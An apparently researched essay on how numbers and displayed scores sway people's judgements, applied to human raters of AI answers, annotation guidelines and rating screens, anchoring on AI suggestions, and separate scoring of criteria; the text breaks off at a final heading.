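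The idea that people's weights shift from task to task has critics too. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) ran three experiments in which people rated the attractiveness of gambles or stated a buying price for them. The order of preference changed with the task, but not as Tversky and colleagues' theory of shifting weights implied. The results fitted a theory in which people combine the information differently in each task. If that also happens with AI answers, a simple adjustment to the weights may not reconcile votes with ratings.

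### Numbers that stand in for the goal

A number often measures something related to what people want instead of the thing itself. Hsee and colleagues give the example of cholesterol, a proxy, or indirect measure, of health. They note that a proxy can be easier or harder to evaluate than the real goal, depending on whether people know which readings are normal.

People may pursue such a number even when it adds nothing. In *Medium Maximization* (2003), Hsee and three co-authors offered people a short task that earned vanilla ice cream or a slightly longer one that earned pistachio. Most preferred the short task. In another version, the short task earned 60 points and the long one 100, and the points could only be exchanged for the same two ice creams. More people chose the long task in this version, although the work and the final rewards were the same. Neither quantification fixation nor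 evaluability obviously predicts this, because the points gave no information about any criterion that people cared about.

*Specification Seeking* (2009), by Hsee and three co-authors, extended the idea to products that people could examine for themselves. Participants could compare the sharpness of photographs from two cameras, yet seeing a resolution figure still made them more likely to choose the sharper camera. Specifications had an influence even when people considered them uninformative, but they affected people's choices more than their liking for the products.

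Specification seeking is the most direct precedent for putting numbers on features readers can already see. It predicts that labeling the heat-pump answers "9 sources" and "2 sources" would bring more votes to the answer with nine, even from readers who had already noticed the difference. A reader who enjoyed the shorter answer more might still vote for the longer one.

### When numbers lose

However, a large body of evidence suggests that people make too little use of numbers. In a survey that Hsee and colleagues cite, people were willing to pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Each respondent saw only one of these numbers. People also tend to give more to help one identified person than a larger group described by a statistic. In a 1973 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to judge whether short personality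 sketches described engineers or lawyers. Their judgments were similar whether engineers were 30% or 70% of the group from which the sketches supposedly came.

Vivid presentation can also outweigh unquantified substance. Hsee and colleagues describe studies in which students rated lively lecturers who said little above duller ones who covered the material in depth. Students can judge liveliness without comparing lecturers, but they may not know how much a lecture should cover. A fluent chatbot answer with little substance could benefit in the same way, even without numbers or countable features.

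*When Is More Better?* says people are insensitive to the size of a number when they rely on feeling instead of calculation, can't tell whether a given value is good, or see only one option at a time. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, link the first condition to the subject and how it is presented. Something emotionally rich, such as a picture of a panda, encourages people to judge by feeling and pay less attention to how many pandas there are. Chang and colleagues' donation experiment suggests that discomfort with numbers may be a further condition.

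These findings are compatible with quantification fixation. The birds survey tested whether people distinguish a large number from a small one, while Chang and colleagues tested whether a criterion gains weight when it is presented as a number instead of a picture or phrase. Their participants also usually saw two options and knew the scale, both of which favour numbers. Without those conditions, a number may carry little weight. For example, a user who receives a single, moving reply about a bereavement is unlikely to care much about an accuracy score of 71 beside it.

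Ease of judgement may be the more general principle. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* defines the evaluability bias as a tendency to weight a criterion by how easy it is to evaluate, even when people would consider something else more relevant on reflection. People may therefore care about a criterion that they give little weight. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (2024) makes this point about major life choices, where people may care very much about what an experience would be like for them but give it little weight because it is so hard to judge. Similarly, raters may care about candour but give it little weight in their ratings.

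### Two answers and six predictions

Suppose an automatic checker gives the long heat-pump answer, A, an accuracy score of 71 and the short one, B, a score of 64. B is more candid about the limits of its information. Raters know that higher scores are better, but not the range or the average. In another version, raters see the words "good" and "fair" instead of the scores.

| Account | Side by side, scores shown | One at a time, scores shown | Words instead of scores |
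|---|---|---|---|
| Quantification fixation | Shift towards A | Probably a shift towards A, on limited evidence | Shift disappears |
| Evaluability | Both criteria count | Scores barely count, so B gains if its candour is noticeable | Accuracy counts for more one at a time |
| Scale compatibility | Shift towards A only if raters respond with a number | The same | Shift disappears |
| Prominence | The more important criterion wins a choice | No clear prediction | No change |
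| Specification seeking | Shift towards A, even if raters can check the facts | Weaker shift if raters say how much they like the answer | Shift disappears |
| Judgement by feeling | The answer that feels better gains | The same, more strongly | Little change |

When raters see the outputs side by side, several accounts predict a shift towards A, so an ordinary vote can't distinguish between them. Separate evaluation is more informative, because a rater who sees only "71" can't tell whether it is good, while the word "good" makes that clear. Evaluability therefore predicts that the words will increase the influence of accuracy, while quantification fixation predicts that they will reduce it. Chang and colleagues' hotel experiment used separate evaluation, but it doesn't settle the matter because participants knew the range.

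Two small changes would separate the explanations further. If evaluability is responsible, telling raters that most answers score between 60 and 75 should greatly increase the score's influence in separate evaluation. If compatibility is responsible, the score's influence should increase when raters are asked for a mark out of 100 instead of a choice. If neither change made a difference but replacing the numerals with words did, the numerals themselves would be the more likely cause.

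## When extra weight on the number is an error

Giving a criterion more weight because it appears as a number is not necessarily a mistake. To call the shift a bias, a critic has to show what the right weight would have been, or at least that the choices can't all be right. Three common tests are to compare the choices with each other, compare them with an outcome, or ask what the judge would endorse on reflection, and these can disagree. *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009) reports the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's argument that researchers' conclusions about people's competence depend on whether they test for coherence or for correspondence with the facts.

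### Choices that conflict

The coherence standard comes from the theory of rational choice. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, state the principle of invariance: if a person would, on reflection, regard two descriptions as describing the same problem, the person should make the same choice under both. Slovic and others call this description invariance. Applied to Chang and colleagues' hotel experiment, the argument runs as follows:

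1. Both versions describe the same two hotels and give the same facts about price and rating.
2. A person who prefers one of the hotels should choose it in both versions.
3. Luxe's share was 18.6 points higher in one version, and random assignment made the two groups alike on average.
4. Therefore, roughly 19 or more in every 100 people would choose Luxe in one version and Milton in the other, and one of those two choices must be wrong.

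The argument doesn't show which choice is wrong. These people may give too much weight to a number, or too little to a row of icons. Chang and colleagues raise the second possibility, suggesting that the effect may partly be "nonquantification neglect". The conclusion also doesn't apply to people who are indifferent between the hotels, since they lose nothing if the format breaks the tie. But if a format broke ties in the same direction for thousands of raters, it would still skew the preference data.

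Sometimes incoherence does show which choice was wrong. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. Neither hotel can be shown to be the wrong choice like this, because each is better on one criterion.

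Expertise may not protect people from incoherence. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which 18% of respondents favoured radiation over surgery for lung cancer when they read how many patients survived each treatment. More favoured it when they read the same statistics as numbers of deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

One objection to the first premise draws on Sher and McKenzie (2006), who argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because listeners learn something from the speaker's choice between them. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of ground beef labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat". A shopper may reasonably infer from the first label that ground beef is usually less lean, and from the second that it is usually less fatty.

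A number might also suggest that somebody measured a criterion with care. Participants in the conference and donation experiments had little reason to think so, because the same committee had scored both criteria for the conference sites and the same auditor, Charity Navigator, had scored both for the charities. Readers have more reason to think so outside the laboratory. The designer of a page comparing AI models decides which criteria to measure and may have picked those for which good measurements exist, so a reader could sensibly give those criteria extra weight.

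Another objection is that incoherence may not matter much. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for evidence that it leaves people worse off. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies, only four tested whether people lost money by reversing their preferences. In those studies, once somebody exploited the reversals, people either made substantially fewer of them or lost substantially less money. In one study, the reversal rate fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. A separate search on description invariance found 11 articles, none of which showed that people ended up worse off, although some studies of negotiation offered indirect evidence.

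Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that finding no evidence of harm from inconsistency doesn't show that it does none. They also left out studies comparing graphs with numbers, so their review doesn't cover quantification fixation. The people who learned to be consistent did so by losing money repeatedly, but a rater who never finds out whether an answer was right gets no such feedback.

Their more basic point is that coherent beliefs can be badly wrong. Someone who gives a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does is coherent, and so is a rater who ignores honesty in every comparison.

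### Whether matching formats are neutral

Chang and colleagues decide which of two conflicting choices is wrong by comparing them with the versions of the promotion experiment in which both criteria had the same format. By either comparison, people chose the ambitious engineer too often when only advancement had a number and too rarely when only retention did.

Judgments made with both criteria in the same format are a fair baseline for the effect of mixing formats, but a shared format can still favour one criterion. In Hsee's experiment with the programmers, experience and grades were both given as numbers, but their relative weight still depended on whether students saw one candidate or two. Results from the all-numbers and all-words versions may also differ, since the experiment comparing them couldn't rule out a moderate gap. If they do, at most one can show what people really prefer,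 and we again have to choose between conflicting answers.

There may be no good way to present all the criteria for judging AI outputs in the same format. Somebody would have to score honesty to show it as a number beside a benchmark result, and a careless score would add error. Removing the benchmark number would avoid the mismatch but lose information.

### Choices that lead to worse outcomes

Under the accuracy standard, extra weight on the number is an error when evidence shows that it worsens an outcome the judge wants. That outcome must be measurable independently of the judge's choice, but there is no need to find a neutral format. Chang and colleagues' paid hiring task meets these requirements. Participants earned 6% less when the less predictive angles score was shown as a number than when the maths score was.

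The same tendency therefore led participants to favour the better predictor in one version and the worse one in the other. It is unclear how much this helped in the first case or hurt in the second, because no group saw both scores in the same format. The 6% difference could be mostly a gain from showing the maths score as a number or mostly a loss from showing the angles score as one.

By this standard, giving numbers extra weight is an error only when they measure the wrong criteria. But many choices have no agreed outcome to check them against. A homeowner could compare a chatbot's forecast of heating costs with next winter's bills, but the bills won't show whether the answer adequately disclosed the forecast's uncertainty. The outcomes that are easiest to check also tend to be numbers, so a critic who relies on them may neglect the unquantified criteria from the start.

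### How much weight a noisy signal deserves

People who favour numbers can reasonably argue that numbers are often more reliable than impressions. A model's accuracy score may summarize hundreds of checked answers, while a colleague's impression of its candour may come from one afternoon's use. This difference in reliability would justify giving the score some extra weight, and a short calculation shows how much.

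Let D be the true difference between two options on some criterion, and let X be the difference that the judge observes. X equals D plus some noise. Across many pairs of options, the true differences average zero and have variance t², and the noise is independent of them and has variance s². If the judge estimates the true difference as b times X, the average squared error is

(1 − b)²t² + b²s²

The first term is the error from shrinking real differences, and the second is the error from letting noise through. Their sum is smallest when b = t²/(t² + s²), a fraction known as the reliability of the signal. The judge should then multiply by how much the criterion matters:

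best weight = importance × t²/(t² + s²)

Suppose that true differences in accuracy and candour both have a variance of 4, and that the noise variance is 1 for the accuracy score and 4 for the impression of candour. The score's reliability is then 4/5 = 0.8, and the impression's is 4/8 = 0.5. If the two criteria matter equally, the accuracy score should get 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times the weight of the impression.

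Adjusting for reliability can change the choice. If option A leads by 3 points on accuracy and option B leads by 4 on candour, B looks better. After the adjustment, A's lead is worth 2.4 points and B's is worth 2.0, so the judge should choose A.

The formula assumes that the two criteria are unrelated and that their errors are too. It also counts all error as noise, including errors that recur. Suppose an automatic checker approves any citation that leads to a real page, even if the page doesn't support the claim. Repeated runs will give the same score, but that score will be a poor measure of accuracy. Reliability also depends on how much the options differ. If the variance of true differences in accuracy fell from 4 to 1, as it might among closely matched models, the reliability of the same score would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

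None of this justifies the shift in Chang and colleagues' experiments, where the format doesn't change how noisy a score is. A worker who got 8 out of 10 in the maths game got that score whether the participant reads "8/10" or sees a bar filled to 80%. If the maths score's greater reliability justifies giving it 1.6 times the weight of the angles score, it does so whichever of the two is shown as a number.

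The exception is the extra noise from people misreading a bar or a phrase. To reduce reliability from 0.8 to 0.5 in the example above, misreading would have to add noise with a variance of 3, three times that of the noise in the score itself. That seems unlikely in the hiring task, where the typical participant read the bars correctly, or in the promotion experiment, where a key gave the percentage for each phrase. But the typical reading doesn't show how much individual readings varied, so misreading might justify a small part of the shift.

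Someone could still defend trusting numbers as a good habit that fails only when researchers assign the numbers at random. Arkes and colleagues favour judging strategies this way, by how well they suit the environment where people use them. For AI outputs, the defence depends on which criteria get numbers. A computer can measure an answer's length without error, but length could be mostly noise as a measure of quality.

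### Formulas against experts

Research on expert prediction seems to support trusting numbers. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on outcomes such as success in training and reoffending. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that putting the predictors on a common scale and adding them up with equal weights was often enough to beat experts.

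However, Meehl and Dawes were comparing ways to combine information, which could include human impressions. A formula can use an interviewer's rating of a candidate as easily as a test score. Dawes thought that people were good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they found. His work therefore supports having people rate candour and adding the rating to the accuracy score with a fixed weight. It doesn't support letting a judge's weights change when a score is shown as a bar instead of a numeral, because a formula removes that kind of inconsistency.

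Defenders of expert judgement have three main replies:

- **Formulas miss rare but decisive facts.** Meehl's own example was a formula that predicts a professor's trips to the cinema and doesn't know that the professor has just broken a leg. An invented court case in an otherwise excellent legal answer may be similar. The usual response is that experts see too many exceptions, and often lose accuracy when they overrule a formula.
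- **Some of the comparisons were unfair.** Critics complained that clinicians had to make unfamiliar predictions, or to work without the interviews they normally rely on.
- **The research needs an outcome to predict.** Nobody can show that a formula judges tone better than a person does without first agreeing on what good tone is.

The last reply seems the most important for AI, because it limits the research to criteria where the accuracy standard already applies.

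### What the judge would endorse

Suppose a homeowner votes for a long answer about heat pumps because of a label that reads "9 sources", then learns that the label changed the vote and wishes it hadn't. The extra weight on the number was a mistake by the homeowner's own standards, even if nobody can measure an outcome. This argument holds only if reflection would lead to a stable view that differs from the original vote and deserves more authority than the vote does.

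Tversky and Kahneman found that people were "very surprised" to learn that their two reasonable-looking choices had together left them worse off. There is no comparable evidence for quantification fixation, because Chang and colleagues didn't show participants both formats and ask which choice they would keep. Some participants might have called the change in their choice a mistake, while others might have stood by it because they trust numbers more.

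Reflection could also lead people to give numbers more weight for a poor reason. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews evidence that people look for reasons they can easily justify to themselves and others. A manager who has to explain a choice of AI model to a board may think for a long time and then rely on the benchmark score because it is easy to defend, not because it matters most.

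Slovic argues more broadly that there may be no true weight to discover, because people often construct a preference while answering the question. He illustrates this with Tversky and Thaler's story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says they "ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research best fits the last umpire's view.

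In one study he describes, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When others did a matching task instead, only 4% of their answers implied that choice. In another study, 41% of people preferred cleaner air to a better computer when choosing but put a higher price on the computer. Two kinds of scale agree on which of two stones is heavier because the stones have a weight before anyone measures them, but people may not have a preference before someone measures it.

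A numeral can't distort a rater's real weight for accuracy if the rater had none before seeing the screen. This is plausible for someone comparing two long answers on an unfamiliar subject, and it might help explain why raters are often inconsistent. It is less plausible where people already have firm views, and the format can't have created preferences from nothing in the experiments where the same option won in either format.

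Slovic does not treat all constructed preferences as equally good. He judges them by the process behind them, which should be "transparent, logical, and free of arbitrariness". A vote that depends on which criterion a designer happened to quantify fails this test. He also cites a proposal that survey designers should see themselves as architects who help build a defensible expression of value, rather than archaeologists who uncover one. On this view, whoever designs a rating screen shares responsibility for the preferences it produces.

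### When the metric becomes the value

Over time, a number may change what people care about. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple who bought Fitbits and then skipped the opera on a holiday with friends because it involved too few steps. Value capture happens when someone with rich or still-developing values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, often a metric, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning without being adapted to their circumstances.

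People can use a metric without undergoing value capture. For example, someone might count steps as a proxy for health and stop if it isn't making them healthier. Nguyen also distinguishes wholesale capture, where people come to describe their values differently, from application capture, where they describe their values as before but judge success by the metric. In application capture, an academic may still say they love truth while judging every article by its citations. Similarly, an AI developer might say that it wants helpful models but treat any rise in win rate as an increase in helpfulness.

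Nguyen's main evidence comes from Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's sociological study of American law school rankings. Before the rankings, applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most seemed to assume that they should attend the highest-ranked school they could. Nguyen acknowledges that some of this was ordinary self-interest, because employers also look at rankings. Nguyen's other example avoids this problem because no concrete rewards were involved. Governments became very invested in their position on the United Nations' Human Development Index, even though its creators had warned that it was a gross oversimplification.

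Nguyen thinks value capture is sometimes acceptable. People may choose it knowingly, because a clear target motivates them and makes their goals easy to explain to others. But institutions design metrics to be easy to collect and compare at scale, so the metrics are unlikely to fit a particular person or group as well as values refined through experience. A climber who is miserable chasing harder grades, as Nguyen was, can switch to looking for elegant routes, but only if they notice that grades are a poor target for them.

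Quantification fixation and value capture therefore call for different tests. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, changing the format is enough to reveal the shift. A developer captured by win rates might make the same decision whether the rate appeared as a numeral or a bar, and might endorse that decision on reflection, because the developer now defines a better model as one with a higher win rate. To detect the problem, someone would have to go back to the original purpose and check, for example, whether users with draughty houses were getting advice they could rely on.

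## What annotation guidelines and rating screens put into numbers

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, participants read one criterion as a number and the other as a picture or a phrase. People who rate AI outputs may be in the same position, depending on what developers ask them to judge and what appears on their screens. Published guidelines show that raters produce many numbers but seldom see any while judging.

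### What developers ask raters to judge

The best-known early guidelines were written for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Coyne reports that OpenAI asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Raters gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7, with no separate scale for any of these three criteria. They also answered yes-or-no questions about specific faults and ranked several outputs for the same request.

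OpenAI also told raters how to resolve conflicts between the criteria. While it was collecting training data, raters were to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first, although raters could still prefer a much more helpful output if it was only slightly less truthful and little was at stake. The guidelines mentioned length only as a fault, counting overly long or rambling answers as less helpful.

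OpenAI's researchers wanted raters to apply the researchers' own preferences, and selected raters partly for agreeing with them. In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", according to a passage of theirs that Coyne quotes. DeepMind asked its raters about narrower rules, such as whether a reply offered financial advice. Coyne argues that OpenAI's wording left raters unsure whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own, and that such confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree. The confusion also leaves raters free to rely on whatever is easiest to judge.

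For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta used a formula instead of raters to trade off helpfulness against safety. Raters chose the better of two answers and said how much better it was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected these judgements separately for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model on each set. The formula used the safety score if the request had been marked as risky or if that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

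NVIDIA split the judgement further for its first two public HelpSteer datasets, from 2023 and 2024. Raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Verbosity meant the amount of detail relative to what the user had asked for, so a high score was not inherently good or bad. When NVIDIA combined the scores into one, it gave verbosity a negative weight. For HelpSteer3, in 2025, raters instead gave one overall preference on a seven-step scale and wrote down their reasons.

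The newest public voting site, described in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), is even simpler. Visitors pick the answer they prefer and can react to individual messages. The site is the French government's counterpart to Arena and had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026.

| Guidelines or site | What people record | Who weighs the criteria against each other |
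|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Overall score from 1 to 7, yes-or-no faults, a ranking | The rater, following OpenAI's rule |
| Llama 2, 2023 | A choice and its strength, for helpfulness or for safety | Meta, through a formula |
| HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, 2023–24 | Five scores from 0 to 4 | Whoever combines the scores |
| HelpSteer3, 2025 | One preference in seven steps, with reasons | The rater |
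| compar:IA, 2026 | A vote, with optional reactions | The voter |

The guidelines have not moved steadily towards more numbers. NVIDIA began with five scores and later returned to a single comparison, which again leaves raters to weigh the criteria themselves. Several of the guidelines include honesty or truthfulness, but they usually leave raters to judge it without a unit or examples showing how much helpfulness a given amount of it is worth.

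### Numbers that raters read and numbers that they give

A rater's score is the result of the judgement and can't have influenced it. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a typical scoring task in which people read a model's response and enter one score for its overall quality, using fractions if they want to express uncertainty.

Raters are in the same position as Chang and colleagues' participants only when the screen already shows a number, such as the share of tests a program passed, a confidence figure, or a score from an automatic checker.

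The two kinds of number can appear together on a screen that asks for several scores in turn. Someone who has just entered 4 and 2 for the correctness of two answers may look back at those scores when choosing the better answer overall. If the screen didn't ask for a score on tone, the rater has numbers for correctness but only an impression of tone. Guidelines that score some criteria and leave the rest to a final overall choice could therefore accidentally recreate the laboratory's mix of quantified and unquantified criteria.

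Voting sites generally avoid the problem by showing very little before the vote. On compar:IA, visitors see the models' names and an estimate of the energy they used only after voting. The energy figure therefore can't distract visitors from the quality of the French, but those who care about energy can't take it into account.

Where AI assists raters, the rating screen shows them machine judgements. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) presents a tool for testing AI applications. Its reviewers see labels suggested by a language model, with the relevant claims highlighted. Shah and colleagues warn that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater.

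### How far a displayed judgement pulls the rater

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to stay close to a value or an answer that the person has already seen. The most relevant evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, whose fact-checking raters sometimes saw the assistant's confidence as a percentage. They assigned about 72 raters to each of ten versions of the screen. The main analysis used 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence in its verdict was 62% or less. Those verdicts were right only about 60% of the time.

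Unassisted raters correctly judged 61.5% of the sentences on which the assistant's verdict was wrong. Raters who saw the wrong verdict and its confidence percentage did significantly worse (p = 0.042), at about 53% by a rough conversion of the regression coefficient. Accuracy fell to about 46% among raters who also saw the assistant's evidence and reasoning. It was about 43% among raters who saw the verdict, evidence and reasoning without the percentage, so the drop did not depend on the percentage.

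When the assistant's verdict was wrong, raters who saw it without a confidence figure scored between about 53% and 57%. Adding the figure therefore lowered their accuracy by perhaps four points at most, and possibly not at all. This means the figure probably did little to make people trust the assistant too much, even though the verdict alone had no statistically significant effect. Jain and colleagues report no direct test of the difference between the two screens.

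The figures on these screens were also low, and the raters had been told roughly what they meant. Raters who gave extra weight to "low (58%)" should have trusted the verdict less. It seems more likely that the verdict and the fluent reasoning persuaded them and that the percentage did little to reduce their trust. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number from that of the word "low", because the two always appeared together.

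Showing raters only search results and quoted evidence raised overall accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, and no other form of help raised it. The evidence helped when the assistant's hidden verdict was right and did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong. In a later round, the raters had become better at the task, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full display, including verdicts and confidence, now made raters less accurate than people working alone, so practice had not taught them to ignore it. Jain and colleagues tried a bonus for accuracy in a separate experiment, using the full display without the confidence figure, but the bonus did not teach raters to ignore the display either.

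People also anchor on machine suggestions that contain no numbers. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. When the experts worked alone, they agreed with about 44% of the topics that a language model had assigned to the same documents. When they could see the model's suggestions, they agreed with about 71% and worked more than twice as fast. The increase in agreement is large, but the sample is very small, and without an independent list of correct topics, we can't tell whether the suggestions misled the experts or gave them good ideas they would have missed.

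Anchoring of this size would matter for tools like *Project Kaleidoscope*, because the reviewers who see the machine's suggested labels also provide the labels used to check machine judges. If the suggestions sway reviewers, a judge that makes similar mistakes will appear to agree with people more than it really does. As a precaution, the tool makes reviewers choose a label from the full list instead of clicking "approve" or "reject".

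*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for that precaution. In the study, 2,784 people checked suggested emissions figures that were taken from company reports and presented as the output of an AI system. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. By contrast, choosing from a list takes about the same effort whether or not the reviewer agrees with the machine. People with favourable attitudes to AI also missed more errors. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so the results don't measure how far the suggestions moved people from what they would have entered alone.

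Another precaution is to record the rater's own judgement first. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), 15 graders marked student essays, then saw an AI system's scores and confidence levels and decided whether to revise their marks. The first marks are not anchored to the AI's scores, and comparing them with the final marks shows how much each grader revised.

### Words can move choices too

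Displayed information can have a large effect even when it isn't numeric. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked 21 crowdworkers which of two AI answers they trusted more. One answer drew on relevant sources, and the other on weak sources or the model's memory. The workers then judged the same pair again with notes on the answers' quality, such as a warning that an answer "has no traceable origin".

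The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them, a rise of 27 percentage points. This is as large as most of the shifts Chang and colleagues got by moving a number from one criterion to another. Notes would probably have a smaller effect in practice. Here they were always true and always favoured the same answer, and workers had just been asked the same question without them, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Six workers supplied more than half the data.

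The experiment is still encouraging for anyone worried about unquantified criteria. It is hard to tell whether an answer rests on real sources by reading it, but one plain sentence was enough to make many workers take this into account. On subjective questions, though, some workers said they didn't care about sources. Comparison fluency would predict much the same benefit, since the notes made a hidden difference easy to see. The study had no version with scores, so it can't show whether "sourcing: 9/10" would have influenced workers more than the sentence did.

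In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) varied how factuality scores were displayed. They showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films that was roughly half wrong. Each phrase or word had a score from 0 to 1, supposedly assigned by an automatic checker. Participants saw the scores as background colours from red to green, as colours on the doubtful parts only, or as printed numerals with coloured underlines. They liked coloured phrases best and found that version easier to check than plain text.

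Numerals were therefore not generally more appealing. But participants rated a single answer on a single displayed criterion, so they did not have to trade anything off against factuality. The numeric version also used colours, which makes the effect of the numerals harder to isolate.

A search for studies of displayed scores found no experiment that varies which criterion of an AI answer is shown as a number, though the search was not exhaustive. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Raters would compare two answers, one more accurate and the other clearer. Some would see accuracy as a score and clarity as a word, others would see the reverse, and a third group would see both in the same format.

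*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a way to test whether an earlier score biases language models that act as judges. The test gives the judge an earlier score drawn at random from 0 to just under 4 on a five-point scale. Because the score is unrelated to the answer's quality, any influence it has is an error. Using random scores with human raters would show how much they follow a score even when it is uninformative, as distinct from sensibly relying on an informative one.

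### Ratings that change from one occasion to the next

A different weakness of raters' numbers is that the same person may give a different one next time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared ratings that the same person gave to the same or very similar material in two public datasets, both with scales of about 100 points. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and in 36% of pairs in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was.

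One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems the maximum harm rating of 100, but gave a differently worded request for much the same thing 0. The researchers think that the first person had no real opinion and that the second was probably reacting to the wording. A 100-point scale is more precise than people's opinions of a greeting, but the researchers didn't test whether a coarser scale would work better.

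In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters also gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The abstract attributes the 13 points to removing these raters, but in the results the figure is the gap between the two halves. If each half supplied the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

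Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a directional bias and not just noise. A simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that strict raters, who rate almost everything near 100, have little room to be inconsistent and so will look more reliable on a scale with a fixed top. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

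If people's ratings of kindness or harm vary a lot from day to day, they will correlate only weakly with anything else in the data, including which answer people prefer overall. Length could then appear to matter more than kindness partly because an analyst can count words without error.

### Scoring each criterion separately

An obvious remedy for uneven weights is to score each criterion separately, as HelpSteer did. A rater who must score accuracy separately can't quietly let an answer's length make up for its errors. Coyne also recommends splitting up annotation, but because the right people to judge facts may not be the right people to judge what a community finds offensive.

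In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested separate scoring on answers with deliberate flaws. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited the results by hand. Some answers contained false statements, some had spelling or grammatical mistakes, and each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Crowdworkers, a group of better-educated raters and two language models compared the answers in pairs. Wu and Aji converted these comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

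| Type of answer | Crowdworkers | Expert raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

Crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short, correct ones, which corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons if a tie counts as half a win. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while filling it with major errors lowered it by only 66. The often-repeated finding that people prefer false answers to ungrammatical ones is much weaker, with a gap of 10 points, or about 51% of comparisons.

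The expert raters rated the short, correct answers well above the ones with major errors. "Expert" meant having at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so these raters probably contributed careful reading more than knowledge of stress or any other subject. Their ratings are less certain because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. The preference for length may also come partly from the task, because the researchers' criteria included the level of detail.

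Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language, which corrected a clear mistake by GPT-4. In its overall judgements, GPT-4 had placed long answers with about three minor errors 110 points above short, correct ones. When it judged accuracy alone, it placed them 165 points below. GPT-4 evidently could detect many of the errors, but other qualities had outweighed them in its overall judgements. The size of the gain may not carry over to the models that now act as judges, which are far stronger than GPT-4.

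Crowdworkers showed no such improvement. When asked only about accuracy, they still rated the long answers with minor errors 73 points above the short, correct ones. They also rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short answers with no errors (955 and 963). In the published version of the paper, Wu and Aji report no significant improvement in crowd evaluations.

Separate scoring can fix the weights only if people can judge each criterion. A crowdworker who hasn't checked the facts can base an accuracy score only on the answer's general impression, including its length. That score may be worse than none, because anyone who reads it later will take it for a measurement of accuracy. Even the expert raters, judging accuracy alone, rated long answers with several minor errors as highly as short answers with none.

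### Turning judgement into a checklist

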